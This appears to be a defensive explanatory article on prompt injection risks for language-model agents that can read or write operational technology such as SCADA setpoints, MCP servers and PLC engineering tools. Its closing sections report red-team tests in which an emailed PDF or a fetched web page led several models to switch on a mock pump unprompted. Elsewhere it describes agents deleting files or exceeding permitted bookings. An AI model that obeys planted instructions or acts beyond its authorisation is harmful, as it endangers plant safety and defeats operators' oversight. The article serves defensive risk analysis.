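# Prompt injection and manipulation risks for AI agents with access to operational technology

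## Control systems, language-model agents and prompt injection

Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or change physical processes, including industrial controls, building management systems and automated laboratory equipment. Engineers have begun to connect language models to such systems, some to answer questions about a plant and others to operate its machines. An agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop to carry out a task. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them. The result may be a leaked document in an office or a stopped pump in a plant.

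How far such an attack can get depends on how a control system carries out commands and how a language model handles text.

### How a control system works

The basic unit of a control system is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). In a water tank whose level should stay at three metres, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or motors by a fixed program. The PLC compares the reading with its setpoint, the target of three metres, and calculates a correction. It sends this to an actuator, here the inlet valve, which opens or closes a little. Then the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

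Many PLCs compute the correction by proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If the error *e* is the gap between setpoint and measurement, the output is *K*ₚ·*e* + *K*ᵢ·∫*e* d*t* + *K*𝒹·d*e*/d*t*. The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Engineers tune the three constants to the process.

A wrong setpoint or sensor reading can upset this loop without any change to the PLC's program. If the setpoint becomes five metres, the PLC works towards five metres. If the sensor reports two metres when the tank is full, the PLC opens the valve. Loops also nest, with a value from one serving as the setpoint of another, so a single wrong number can affect several loops.

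A water utility has many such loops, spread over a district. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the software operators use to monitor and control them from one place. A central server polls the field devices at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and sends new setpoints when needed. Operators view the results and change settings on screens called human-machine interfaces. Each value in the system, such as a tank level or a pump's on/off state, has a name, called a tag. A database called a historian stores past measurements and events. Building management follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. A sensor reports a room's temperature, a controller compares it with the setpoint, and a damper lets in more or less air.

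Dangerous processes often have a further layer of protection called a safety instrumented system, which uses separate sensors, logic and actuators to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. On the tank, it might be a second level sensor with its own logic and shut-off valve, which closes when the level nears the rim, whatever the PLC commands. According to NIST, these systems are typically found in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, so a connected office building may well have none. Engineers traditionally kept them physically separate from the ordinary controls, but some newer designs let the two exchange data. In 2017, attackers got malware into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The system shut the process down safely only because its redundant processors detected mismatched code.

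### The Purdue model

Plant engineers commonly describe this equipment with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's networks into layers from the machinery up to the office.

| Level | What belongs there | Example at a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | The tank's level sensor and inlet valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that holds the level |
| 2 | Local supervision | The SCADA screen on which an operator changes the setpoint |
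| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The historian |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | The office system that plans maintenance |

Firewalls normally separate the levels, often with a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network through which all traffic between business and control systems must pass.

In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, published joint guidance with seven partner bodies on AI in operational technology. The guidance maps current uses of AI onto the Purdue levels. Predictive models trained on sensor data typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they flag a failing bearing or forecast maintenance. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, and may use data exported from the plant. An agent with permission to write a setpoint departs from this arrangement because it reads the kinds of documents and messages that circulate at levels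 4 and 5, but its output takes effect at level 2 or level 1.

### Why plants put safety first, and why old equipment obeys

Office IT manages data, so its security staff worry mainly about confidentiality and integrity. NIST ranks human safety first in a plant and protection of the process second, so a security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. Even a momentary stop in the process may be unacceptable, and operators plan outages days or weeks ahead.

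The accidents that NIST lists show the reason for this caution. At NASA, a security patch and its reboot stopped the software controlling a large engineering oven, which caught fire and destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot had also disabled the alarm, so nobody noticed the fire for three and a half hours. At another site, a ping sweep, which is a routine scan for active devices on a network, caused a nine-foot robotic arm on standby to swing through 180 degrees. Actions that are trivial on an office network can move machinery on a control network, and an agent trained mostly on office and programming tasks has little basis for treating the two networks differently.

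Caution about change also keeps old equipment in service. Control components commonly last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and many still use communication protocols designed when only trusted devices were on the network. "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level," NIST notes. A controller using such a protocol carries out any well-formed command and cannot check who sent it. In 2000 a rejected job applicant in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a radio transmitter to interfere with a sewage system on as many as 46 occasions, releasing about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage into rivers and parks.

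CISA acknowledged in February 2026 guidance, quoted by MeriTalk, that secure versions of the main protocols have existed for over two decades. The agency interviewed operators in five sectors to find out why so few use them. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Operators also feared delay, since one standard allows certain protective messages only three milliseconds end to end. They also worried that an expired certificate might cause a safety message to be dropped.

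Wider adoption would help against intruders who impersonate a device, but much less against a misled agent, because an agent with valid credentials from the plant can send harmful commands that are correctly signed.

### How an agent acts

Suppose an operator asks an agent why pump 3 is using more power than last month, and to correct the problem if it can.

1. The software around the model sends it the operator's request, together with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of the tools it may call.
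2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its settings. Here it might be a search of the maintenance records.
3. Software outside the model runs the search and adds the retrieved text to the conversation.
4. The model processes the whole conversation again, retrieved text included, and produces the next call. It may request the pump's readings from the historian, or a new speed setpoint.
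5. The cycle repeats until the model answers in ordinary prose instead of calling a tool.

The model only ever produces text. Whether any of that text moves a pump depends on the software that receives it.

In many recent designs, part of that software follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools and data to a language model. An MCP server sits between the model and the industrial protocol. Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, built such a system for a simulated factory at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. Each machine exposed its functions through OPC UA, a modern industrial standard that presents equipment as named variables and callable methods. An MCP server wrapped each machine's methods as tools. Only the server held the machine's network address; the model received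 each tool's name, description and input format. For older equipment that uses Modbus, which identifies values only by register number, the server must also translate the named request into the right register.

Control Design's *What is model context protocol?* puts the delay from this translation at 10 to 100 milliseconds, while the machine's control loop has to finish in under 10. An agent is therefore too slow to replace the PLC in a fast loop. It works at the supervisory level, where it reads tags, changes setpoints, and starts or stops equipment.

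The same article treats the middle layer as a safeguard because the agent cannot reach the machine without it. That holds only where no other network route exists, and translation by itself checks very little. Unless an engineer has added limits, a server that converts sensible requests into register writes will also convert dangerous ones. Köhle and colleagues added such a limit with a separate program that continually worked out which operations were physically possible and hid the rest from the model. It could stop the agent from unloading a plate that was not there, but a command that was possible and unwise would still have gone through.

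### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the early cases, the attacker was the user, who typed into a chat window to make a model ignore its developer's rules. This is direct prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks by outsiders with no access to the application. Because applications had begun to fetch web pages, emails and files and pass them to the model, an outsider could plant text in one of these sources and influence another person's session when the model retrieved it. The paper names this indirect prompt injection and demonstrates it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and the researchers' own test applications. It likens processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program.

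In a plant, direct injection requires access to the agent's own input, which normally means the attacker is a member of staff or has stolen credentials. Indirect injection requires only that the agent read untrusted input, meaning anything that a person without authority over the plant could have written or altered, such as a contractor's service report or the body of an email. The distinction is less clear when an operator pastes a supplier's message into the chat, because the agent receives an outsider's text with the operator's authority.

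Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, distinguish between a chatbot producing harmful text, which they call a failure of content, and an agent taking a harmful action, which they call a failure of authorisation. This distinction is especially important in an industrial plant. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, cite a physical example from research, a 2025 demonstration in which an emailed invitation could lead an assistant to turn on a boiler.

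### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The system prompt, the operator's request, retrieved manuals and sensor readings are all part of that sequence. Developers tag each part to show whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to give the parts different authority. The model is supposed to use a tool's output as information and never follow instructions in it.

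Ye and colleagues tested how strongly these tags affect the model's internal representation of a text's source. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags varied, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the classifier scored the model's own reasoning as reasoning at 85% on average. The score was 83% with all tags removed and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's words. The model was inferring the source of a passage largely from its style. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) rose from 2% where this confusion about sources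 was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

There are proofs that better training cannot completely solve this problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) considers any system in which trusted and untrusted text share one token stream and only the content of the tokens determines which parts count as commands. Whatever boundary the model learns, an attacker can write text that falls on the wrong side of it, because the attacker can use the same tokens the model relies on to identify commands. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reaches a similar result for models that represent instructions and data in the same internal space with nothing enforcing a separation. These theorems rule out a guarantee, but how often a well-trained model will fail has to be measured.

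*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tests an architectural change in which a model receives the system prompt, the user's input and its own response as separate streams. These models resisted prompt injection better than ordinary models, without any security training. They were small, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, so the result is a reason to follow this research but only weak evidence for trusting an agent that a plant could buy today.

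### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a website pastes a visitor's input directly into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and get the database to execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer fixes the query's structure beforehand and leaves a slot for the input, and the database treats anything in the slot as a value, even if it contains SQL.

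In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against equating prompt injection with SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. If a CV contains an instruction to approve the candidate, the model may follow it. Putting the CV in a slot marked "data" does not reliably prevent this, because a language model has no equivalent of a database's parser, which uses SQL's grammar to separate commands from values with certainty. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, including those in the label. David C accepts that labels and training can make an attack harder, but says they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not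 have.

He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he argues, a language model may be the wrong tool. To estimate the possible damage, he suggests that designers assume the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. For an agent that can write setpoints, this means assuming that an outsider could change them as if from the SCADA screen.

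### False data and the agent's own mistakes

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. In data falsification, the attacker supplies false facts or readings that lead the agent to a wrong action. If the historian shows a full tank as nearly empty, an agent assigned to keep it full will reasonably request more water. The method is older than language models, and NIST lists false reports to human operators among the established threats to control systems. The remedies discussed above do not prevent it. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would act on the false level, because the level is data that the model is supposed to use.

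Control systems can also receive wrong data without an attack. In 2008, a software update on a single computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia reset data in the control system. The safety systems treated the missing values as a drop in cooling water and shut the plant down for 48 hours.

Finally, agents can make mistakes without being attacked. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements, and CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. In the simulated factory of Köhle and colleagues, with no attacker present, the best designs solved 93% of production tasks on average. An unsolved task is usually harmless and only leaves a product unfinished. Even so, operators who see an agent issue a strange command cannot tell from the command alone whether an injected instruction,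 a false reading or a plain error caused it. Limiting what the agent can command applies to all three causes, while a filter for planted instructions addresses only the first.

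## Deciding what the agent may read and do

Whoever approves an agent's connection to operational technology has to decide what the agent may read and what it may do. These choices interact, because text from any source the agent reads can influence any action it can take. The simplest way to limit the agent's commands is to withhold the tools that would issue them.

In an invented example, a small water utility pumps water uphill into a storage tank. A PLC runs the pump at a speed setpoint, which operators change from a SCADA screen as demand changes. The utility wants to add a language-model assistant that would read the tank's level history, the station's alarms, bulletins from the pump's supplier and the work orders that contractors fill in after each visit. The assistant could also change the setpoint.

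The utility need not grant all of this. It can choose among five levels of authority.

| Authority | What the assistant could do at the pumping station |
|---|---|
| Reading exported data | Search a copy of last month's tank levels and alarms |
| Reading live data | Look up the present tank level and pump speed |
| Advising an operator | Recommend a new pump speed, which the operator may or may not enter |
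| Editing control programs or work orders | Change the PLC's program in the engineering software, or raise a job for a contractor |
| Writing to running equipment | Change the speed setpoint itself |

The order reflects how directly a mistake would affect the machinery. A higher level does not always include the lower ones. For example, an agent that writes PLC code in an engineering office may never see a live reading.

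### Reading exported and live data

Real Time Automation (2026), an American maker of industrial connectivity equipment, added an MCP connection to its historian in June. Staff can ask an assistant which line had the most downtime on the last shift, and it searches the stored records for the answer. The announcement describes only querying and mentions no way to write to a PLC. An agent with only this access may leak production data or give a wrong answer, but it has no tool for changing the process.

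An agent that reads live data needs a standing connection to the control system, and that connection may also allow it to write. Prosys OPC's *Prosys Forge 2026.1 Released* announces an MCP interface for connecting agents to OPC UA data on the factory floor. OPC UA supports both reading and writing, and the company does not state in the announcement which kind of access an agent gets. A buyer who wants a read-only connection would have to ask the company whether the interface provides one, then test that the agent cannot write.

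### Advising an operator

An adviser needs to know the plant well. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) measured how much that knowledge helps. They studied an air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that dries air for a test chamber, and built nine tasks from its records. Four of the tasks came from real incidents, such as an abnormal oscillation in the drying unit. The agents could query the recorded data but could not change anything. Each task had at least one plausible way to misjudge the situation.

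When the researchers added a long text describing the plant's sensors, known faults, links between equipment and past lessons, the agents avoided the most plausible misjudgement about 20 percentage points more often. The four models ranged from 9 billion to about 750 billion parameters, and the smallest gained as much in overall score as the largest. All four had downloadable weights, so a plant could run such a model without sending its data to an outside company.

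Agents used lessons from the operating journal when the researchers put them directly into the prompt, but seldom when the agents had to find them with a search tool. This result comes from a single plant, but it suggests that a text checked by the plant's own engineers may help an agent more than free access to every document. Limiting the agent to such a text also gives outsiders fewer places to hide instructions.

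In buildings, current research also supports an advisory role best. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). They recommend trials of limited uses under human supervision, such as tidying inconsistent tag names, answering operators' questions from manuals, and explaining the output of a conventional controller.

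An agent's advice can still do harm when someone follows it. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* describes a hypothetical technician who loses her remote connection after a software update. An agent identifies the update as the cause and advises her to remove it. Removing it restores the connection but also brings back the security flaw that the update had fixed.

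### Editing control programs and work orders

Vendors have given agents the most authority in engineering software. Siemens' *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026) presents the Eigen Engineering Agent, which works inside TIA Portal, the company's software for programming PLCs. The agent writes PLC code, builds operator screens and configures devices. According to Siemens, more than 100 companies in 19 countries use it. It is designed to edit the project, so it has that authority from the start. Blockport's *Siemens launches Eigen AI for automated PLC and HMI engineering* adds that the agent presents its results for human review and approval.

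CODESYS, a smaller supplier, has instead opened its engineering tools to outside models. ABI Research's *CODESYS Catches Up to Leading PLC Engineering Suppliers* reports that a model connected through MCP can run 20 of the company's services on its own, including code generation and testing.

Code in an engineering project does nothing to a machine until someone loads it into the PLC. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, built their assistant around that gap. It works in four steps:

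1. It answers questions in text and calls no tools.
2. It displays code when the engineer asks for it.
3. It compiles the code when the engineer starts the compiler, and returns any errors.
4. It loads the program into the PLC once the engineer explicitly confirms.

Kersting and Benndorf, of the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, demonstrated this on a machine that sorts coloured metal discs. They had to explain the machine's physical layout to the model because the list of signals and labels did not show where the parts were or what each signal meant. A program can therefore use the right tag names and compile without errors but still do the wrong thing. The researchers have so far tried the assistant only on this machine and plan a quantitative evaluation.

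Laboratories have a similar arrangement. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed AutoLabs, an agent that turns a chemist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot, and a human reviews the instructions before the robot runs them. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that results improved markedly when an expert systems engineer worked with the agent, but even the expert missed errors, including an unintended delay step that disabled a timed experiment.

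A bad setpoint starts to affect the process at once, but an error in a program may have no effect for months, until a particular condition triggers it. Work orders also take effect after a delay, because a person has to carry them out. If an agent raises a work order for the wrong pump, a contractor may shut down a healthy one a week later because the order appears to come from the utility.

### Writing to running equipment

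At least one major SCADA product can already give an agent the authority that the invented utility is considering. ETM professional control, a Siemens subsidiary, makes the SCADA software WinCC OA and the *WinCC OA MCP Server*, which connects that software to AI assistants. One suggested request in the server's instructions is to set a pump's setpoint to 50%. Siemens lists "controlled execution of operational commands" among the purposes of linking cloud-based language models to WinCC OA in this way.

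An engineer chooses which tools the server offers by listing them in a configuration file. ETM's minimal sample file includes the tool that writes values, so anyone who copies it enables write access. The default tool list in *WinCC OA MCP Server*, a listing in Glama's public directory of MCP servers, also includes writing. ETM does warn that changes made through the server directly affect the connected industrial processes, and tells users to test in a safe environment first.

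Making the server read-only requires more than leaving out one tool. An earlier version of the instructions from ETM professional control named two tools to exclude. Version 1.3.1 names 19, including tools that change alarm settings, change what the archive stores, and stop parts of the SCADA software. An agent that cannot change a setpoint but can raise an alarm threshold may still leave operators unaware that a tank is overflowing. ETM's example of a read-only configuration includes a tool for OPC UA connections that is on its list of tools to exclude. An engineer should therefore check each tool on the list rather than rely on the label "read-only".

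Other suppliers leave the plant to define what the agent can do. In September 2025, Inductive Automation (2025) announced a module that would open the tags, databases and configuration of Ignition, its widely used SCADA platform, to AI systems through MCP. The trial version described in Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access* contains no tools. A plant's engineers script each action they want to allow, so the agent can write to equipment only if one of those scripts does.

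That default is safer, but later changes to a project can weaken it. The company's sample configuration offers the agent every tool in a project, although engineers can list individual tools instead. Under the sample setting, a colleague who later adds a setpoint-writing script to the project also lets the agent write setpoints, perhaps without knowing that the agent exists. A third-party package for the same platform, *ignition-mcp*, has 43 tools, can only read by default, and requires an explicit opt-in for every write, according to its Socket listing.

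Few trials on running equipment have been published. After the tests on recorded data, Joo and Kim let agents change setpoints on the live air-handling plant through a software layer that enforced fixed limits. In 12 of the 14 live runs, the agents brought the quantity they were controlling into its target range. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 57% to 98%. The trial measured ordinary performance, not resistance to an attacker. Neubauer and colleagues cite a system in a real office where a model issued heating and cooling setpoints based on sensor data, overhead heat maps and occupants' comments.

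Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes an OpenAI agent connected to the automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The system ran more than 36,000 different reactions over several rounds and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark.

### Agents that nobody approved

In all of these cases, someone decides to connect an agent to the plant's systems, but an engineer can also bring one in just by installing an assistant on a work laptop. As Manufacturing Business Technology points out, the assistant runs inside the engineer's logged-in session, so it can reach whatever the engineer can, including SCADA screens and remote access portals. A plant with a policy against AI in its control systems may therefore still have an agent with full engineering rights.

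The article illustrates this with a second invented case. An engineer asks an agent to make his laptop faster, and the agent deletes large files that seem unused. Some of them are the plant's archived production records, stored on a shared drive that he has open through a remote session. He has permission to delete them, so nothing stops the agent.

The article gives no figures for how common such agents are, but a survey by Inductive Automation suggests that desktop assistants are a normal route into control software. The company surveyed people who downloaded the trial module for Ignition, and about 75% were controls or automation engineers. About the same share used Claude Desktop, an assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and around 80% wanted help developing projects. The respondents were volunteers trying a new AI feature, so the survey shows how interested engineers connect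 an agent but doesn't measure how many engineers do.

A list of approved agents therefore doesn't fully show what agents can do in a plant, which depends on the permissions of the engineers' own accounts. If an engineer uses one account for email and for changing setpoints, any assistant on that laptop has the highest level of authority in the table. The assistant has much less authority if the account that can change setpoints works only on a separate machine where nobody can install software.

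### What government agencies advise

The main official guidance on this decision is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the December 2025 document that maps AI uses onto the Purdue model. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it: the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and has four principles:

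- Understand AI, including its particular risks, how developers should build it securely, and what staff need to learn.
- Consider whether and how to use AI in the plant, which covers the business case, data security, vendors and integration with old equipment.
- Establish governance, with clear responsibilities, testing and attention to regulation.
- Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that people can monitor the system and the plant can run without it.

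Owners should make the business case for AI before deciding its permissions. The agencies advise them to ask whether AI suits the task better than other technologies, and whether an established method already meets the need. In the agencies' fictional example, a company considering AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead first sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. At the invented pumping station, a PLC loop already adjusts the pump to hold the tank's level, so an assistant would have to offer something the loop cannot.

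CISA and its partner agencies say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions because the models are unreliable and tend to hallucinate. In this guidance, safety means preventing physical harm to people or property, so the judgement rules out an agent that decides whether to override a high-level shutdown, but does not by itself rule out one that adjusts a pump within its normal range. For active control of that kind, the agencies advise owners to limit what AI does without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also prefer designs that send data out without giving the AI system lasting access to the plant.

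Owners can also give an AI authority by buying equipment, since some industrial devices now have AI built in. The agencies advise owners to use their contracts to require details of these features and the ability to switch them off.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies and published in May 2026, covers agents in any organisation and gives stricter advice on authority. Organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. A utility that follows this advice must be able to show that changing its pump's speed is low-risk before it lets an agent do so.

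Much of the document concerns privileges, because an agent's privileges determine how much harm it can do. In one scenario, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent performed every action under its own identity. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, which could also arise at a water utility if an attacker compromised a weather feed that an agent uses.

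In their guidance, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires. An agent should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them, and it should not be able to change its own privileges. The agencies also advise owners to give agents little autonomy at first, extend it as experience accumulates, and withdraw it after failures. They suggest separate roles for agents that read and agents that act.

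In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate pointed to an incident that shows the risk exists even without an attacker. According to ABC News, an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved either step, both of which the assistant's permissions allowed.

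### The case for write access and the case against

Vendors argue for write access mainly on the grounds of productivity. Siemens contrasts assistants that generate suggestions with an agent that plans, executes and checks engineering work from start to finish. It quotes one customer, the equipment maker ANDRITZ Metals, as reporting faster software development and quicker, more targeted fixes. Suppliers also face commercial pressure. ABI Research warns that scepticism about AI could leave them uncompetitive, though it concedes that caution may be tenable for now because industrial customers adapt slowly.

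These arguments concern engineering work, where someone can review and test a program before it reaches a machine. They give little support for letting an agent change setpoints on running equipment.

Researchers who run automated laboratories have a better argument for letting agents act without human approval of each step. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, each result feeds the next experiment, day and night. Scientific American reports that the lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Requiring approval for every step would remove most of that advantage. But speed did not guarantee sound conclusions. The lab's team had to correct a prominent 2023 paper after outside researchers questioned whether its materials were really new.

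The thin record of use in plants and buildings weighs against write access. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies, of which only four reached the pilot stage and none reported sustained operation. They classed none as ready for industry now, three as nearly ready and 63 as research only. They also found that systems with high scores could be unstable. One model diagnosed faults in air-handling units with nearly 100% accuracy but needed separate retraining for other types of equipment, and another system gave different recommendations from one run to the next.

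Some of this evidence is ageing. The review covers work up to March 2026, and the fault-diagnosis model was a version of GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. Newer models would probably diagnose faults better, but they would still lack a record of long-term operation, and an attacker could still do just as much with the agent's permissions.

The disagreement depends largely on how much delay human approval adds. Waiting for a person greatly slows a laboratory that runs thousands of reactions. A storage tank, however, takes hours to fill, and an operator can enter a recommended pump speed in a minute. At the invented pumping station, an agent that only gives advice would therefore provide most of the benefit whenever an operator is on duty.

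The utility might still want the assistant to act at night, when the station is unstaffed, although a PLC loop can hold the level without a language model. Unlike the loop, the assistant can use written information. For example, it could slow the pump because a supplier's bulletin warns of bearing failures and a contractor has noted unusual vibration. People outside the utility write both documents, so the ability that best justifies giving the assistant write access also gives outsiders a way to influence the pump.

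## Finding the inputs an outsider can write to

A supplier's bulletin plainly comes from outside the utility, but the source of other inputs is less obvious. A work order is stored in the utility's password-protected database, but a contractor wrote the text. An alarm from the utility's own SCADA software may include a comment that a visiting technician added three years ago. An input is untrusted because of who could have written or altered it, which is often unclear from where it is stored. The utility has to trace everything the assistant reads back to its possible authors before deciding what the assistant may do.

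### Tracing an input to its author

Security engineers usually begin with a data flow diagram, which shows the people, programs and databases in a system, with an arrow for each movement of data. They then draw trust boundaries around the parts that one owner controls. The engineers ask what could go wrong wherever an arrow crosses a boundary, because the owner cannot assume that its own staff wrote the data.

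Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, applied this method to a ground robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. They drew one boundary around the server that prepares the model's input and another around the robot. Data crossed these boundaries in six places: the operator's requests, the exchange with the cloud model, an external camera, outside services such as web resources, the link between server and robot, and the robot's contact with its surroundings. They did this analysis on paper and did not test attacks on a robot.

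Two of their crossings are easy to overlook at a plant. First, the company that hosts the model may run its own tools, such as web search, while answering a request. Outside text then reaches the model without passing through software the plant's owner controls, so the owner's filters can't check it. Second, the robot's surroundings are an input, because its cameras pick up whatever someone has placed there. Nagaraja and colleagues list an "unwitting" user as a possible source of attack, which fits an operator who pastes a supplier's message into the chat.

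For the invented pumping station, an engineer could do the tracing in six steps:

1. List everything that enters the model's token stream. A full log of real sessions is the best starting point because it includes text that nobody thinks of as input, such as file names, error messages, tool descriptions and notes the agent saved earlier.
2. Follow each item back, copy by copy, to the keyboard, sensor or program where it originated.
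3. At every stop on the way, write down who can add or change text. This includes people with shared passwords, former contractors whose accounts still work, and suppliers with remote access.
4. Write down each check between those people and the agent, and what exactly it checks.
5. Mark the item as untrusted if anyone on its list lacks authority over the plant.
6. Follow the agent's own output. If the agent saves notes or fills in work orders that it will later read, and untrusted text went into them, they get the same mark.

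Suppose the assistant now reads the duty inbox, the pump manuals and a site camera, in addition to the four sources the utility first planned. It also receives advice on when electricity for pumping is cheap from an agent that the electricity supplier runs. The finished list might look like this.

| What the assistant reads | Who could write or alter it | Existing check |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the duty inbox | Anyone who knows the address | A spam filter, which looks for malware and fraud |
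| The pump supplier's bulletins | The supplier's staff, and anyone who breaks into its website | None after download |
| Contractors' work orders | Any contractor with a login, and anyone who shares it | A supervisor checks hours and parts before payment, often days later |
| Alarm comments | Operators, visiting technicians, anyone at an unlocked SCADA screen | A login that the whole shift shares |
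| Tag and device names | The firm that installed the system, and whoever set up a replacement sensor | An acceptance test, which shows that the signals work |
| Pump manuals, found by search | The manufacturer, and anyone who can save a file to the shared drive | Folder permissions |
| Site camera images | Anyone who can put an object in view | A fence |
| Tank level history | Anyone who can reach the sensor, its radio link or the historian | An alarm if a reading leaves its normal range |
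| Messages from the electricity supplier's agent | The electricity supplier, and anyone whose text that agent reads | An encrypted connection, which confirms the sender |
| The operator's request | The operator, and the author of anything the operator pastes in | A personal login |

Most of these inputs are already checked, but the checks were designed for other problems. The supervisor checks whether the invoice is right, and the acceptance test checks whether the new sensor reports a level. Neither would catch an instruction in a comment field, because only people read that field before the utility connected an agent, and an odd sentence there could do little harm.

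The tank level is the only item in the list that consists purely of numbers. Numbers can be false but cannot carry instructions, so the level history exposes the assistant only to data falsification. Tag and device names are text, though they look as harmless as numbers, and someone outside the utility chose many of them. Comments, work orders and emails are free text with plenty of room, so an outsider can use them to plant an instruction or state a false fact.

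If the assistant looks up a manual by searching the shared drive, the text it finds could come from anyone who can save a file where it searches, not just the manufacturer's technical writers. The work-order database existed long before the assistant, so connecting the two exposes the assistant to text from everyone who has ever filled in a form, including firms the utility stopped using years ago.

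The encrypted connection shows that a message came from the electricity supplier's agent, but not what that agent had been reading. To find that out, the utility would have to ask the supplier for a similar table. If the supplier cannot produce one, the cautious course is to treat the agent's messages like email from a stranger.

### A document, a web page and a mock SCADA system

*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* describes how an independent researcher, veganmosfet, tried one of these paths in July 2025. The test connected Claude Desktop, running Claude Sonnet 4, to a real open-source MCP server that gives an assistant read and write access to WinCC V8, a Siemens SCADA product. The SCADA system behind the server was a simple mock-up the researcher built, so there was no physical pump.

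The engineer asked the assistant to summarise a PDF that had arrived by email. The assistant produced a normal summary of what appeared to be a request for a salary review, but it also wrote a value to the pump's tag, which the engineer had not asked for. An attacker needs only the engineer's email address for this, not a password or access to the plant. The attack depended on the engineer having already given the write tool standing approval.

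The article's account of damaged machines is a story built around the test. The researcher reported one model and no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the path exists but not how often an attacker could use it. An engineer listing the inputs to the job of running the pump would never have included a letter about someone's salary, yet the letter mattered because one assistant handled both the office work and the pump. The list therefore has to cover everything a given assistant reads, for any purpose. If a plant lets engineers use a single desktop assistant for everything, the list has no clear end.

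In November 2025 the same researcher, veganmosfet, compared six models in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*. The test used a home-made agent connected to another mock SCADA system with a handful of tags. This time the injection came through a web page that the user asked the agent to fetch or summarise. All six models switched on the simulated pump.

Four models with downloadable weights, from 4 billion to 230 billion parameters, acted on the same planted text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a different text, and GPT-5 took the most work to manipulate. Every model called the write tool even though its description included a warning that it directly controlled real industrial equipment. When asked afterwards why they had not sought permission, the models apologised. GPT-5 replied that it should never make such a change without clear authorisation, so a model's account of its own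 rules is not evidence that it will follow them.

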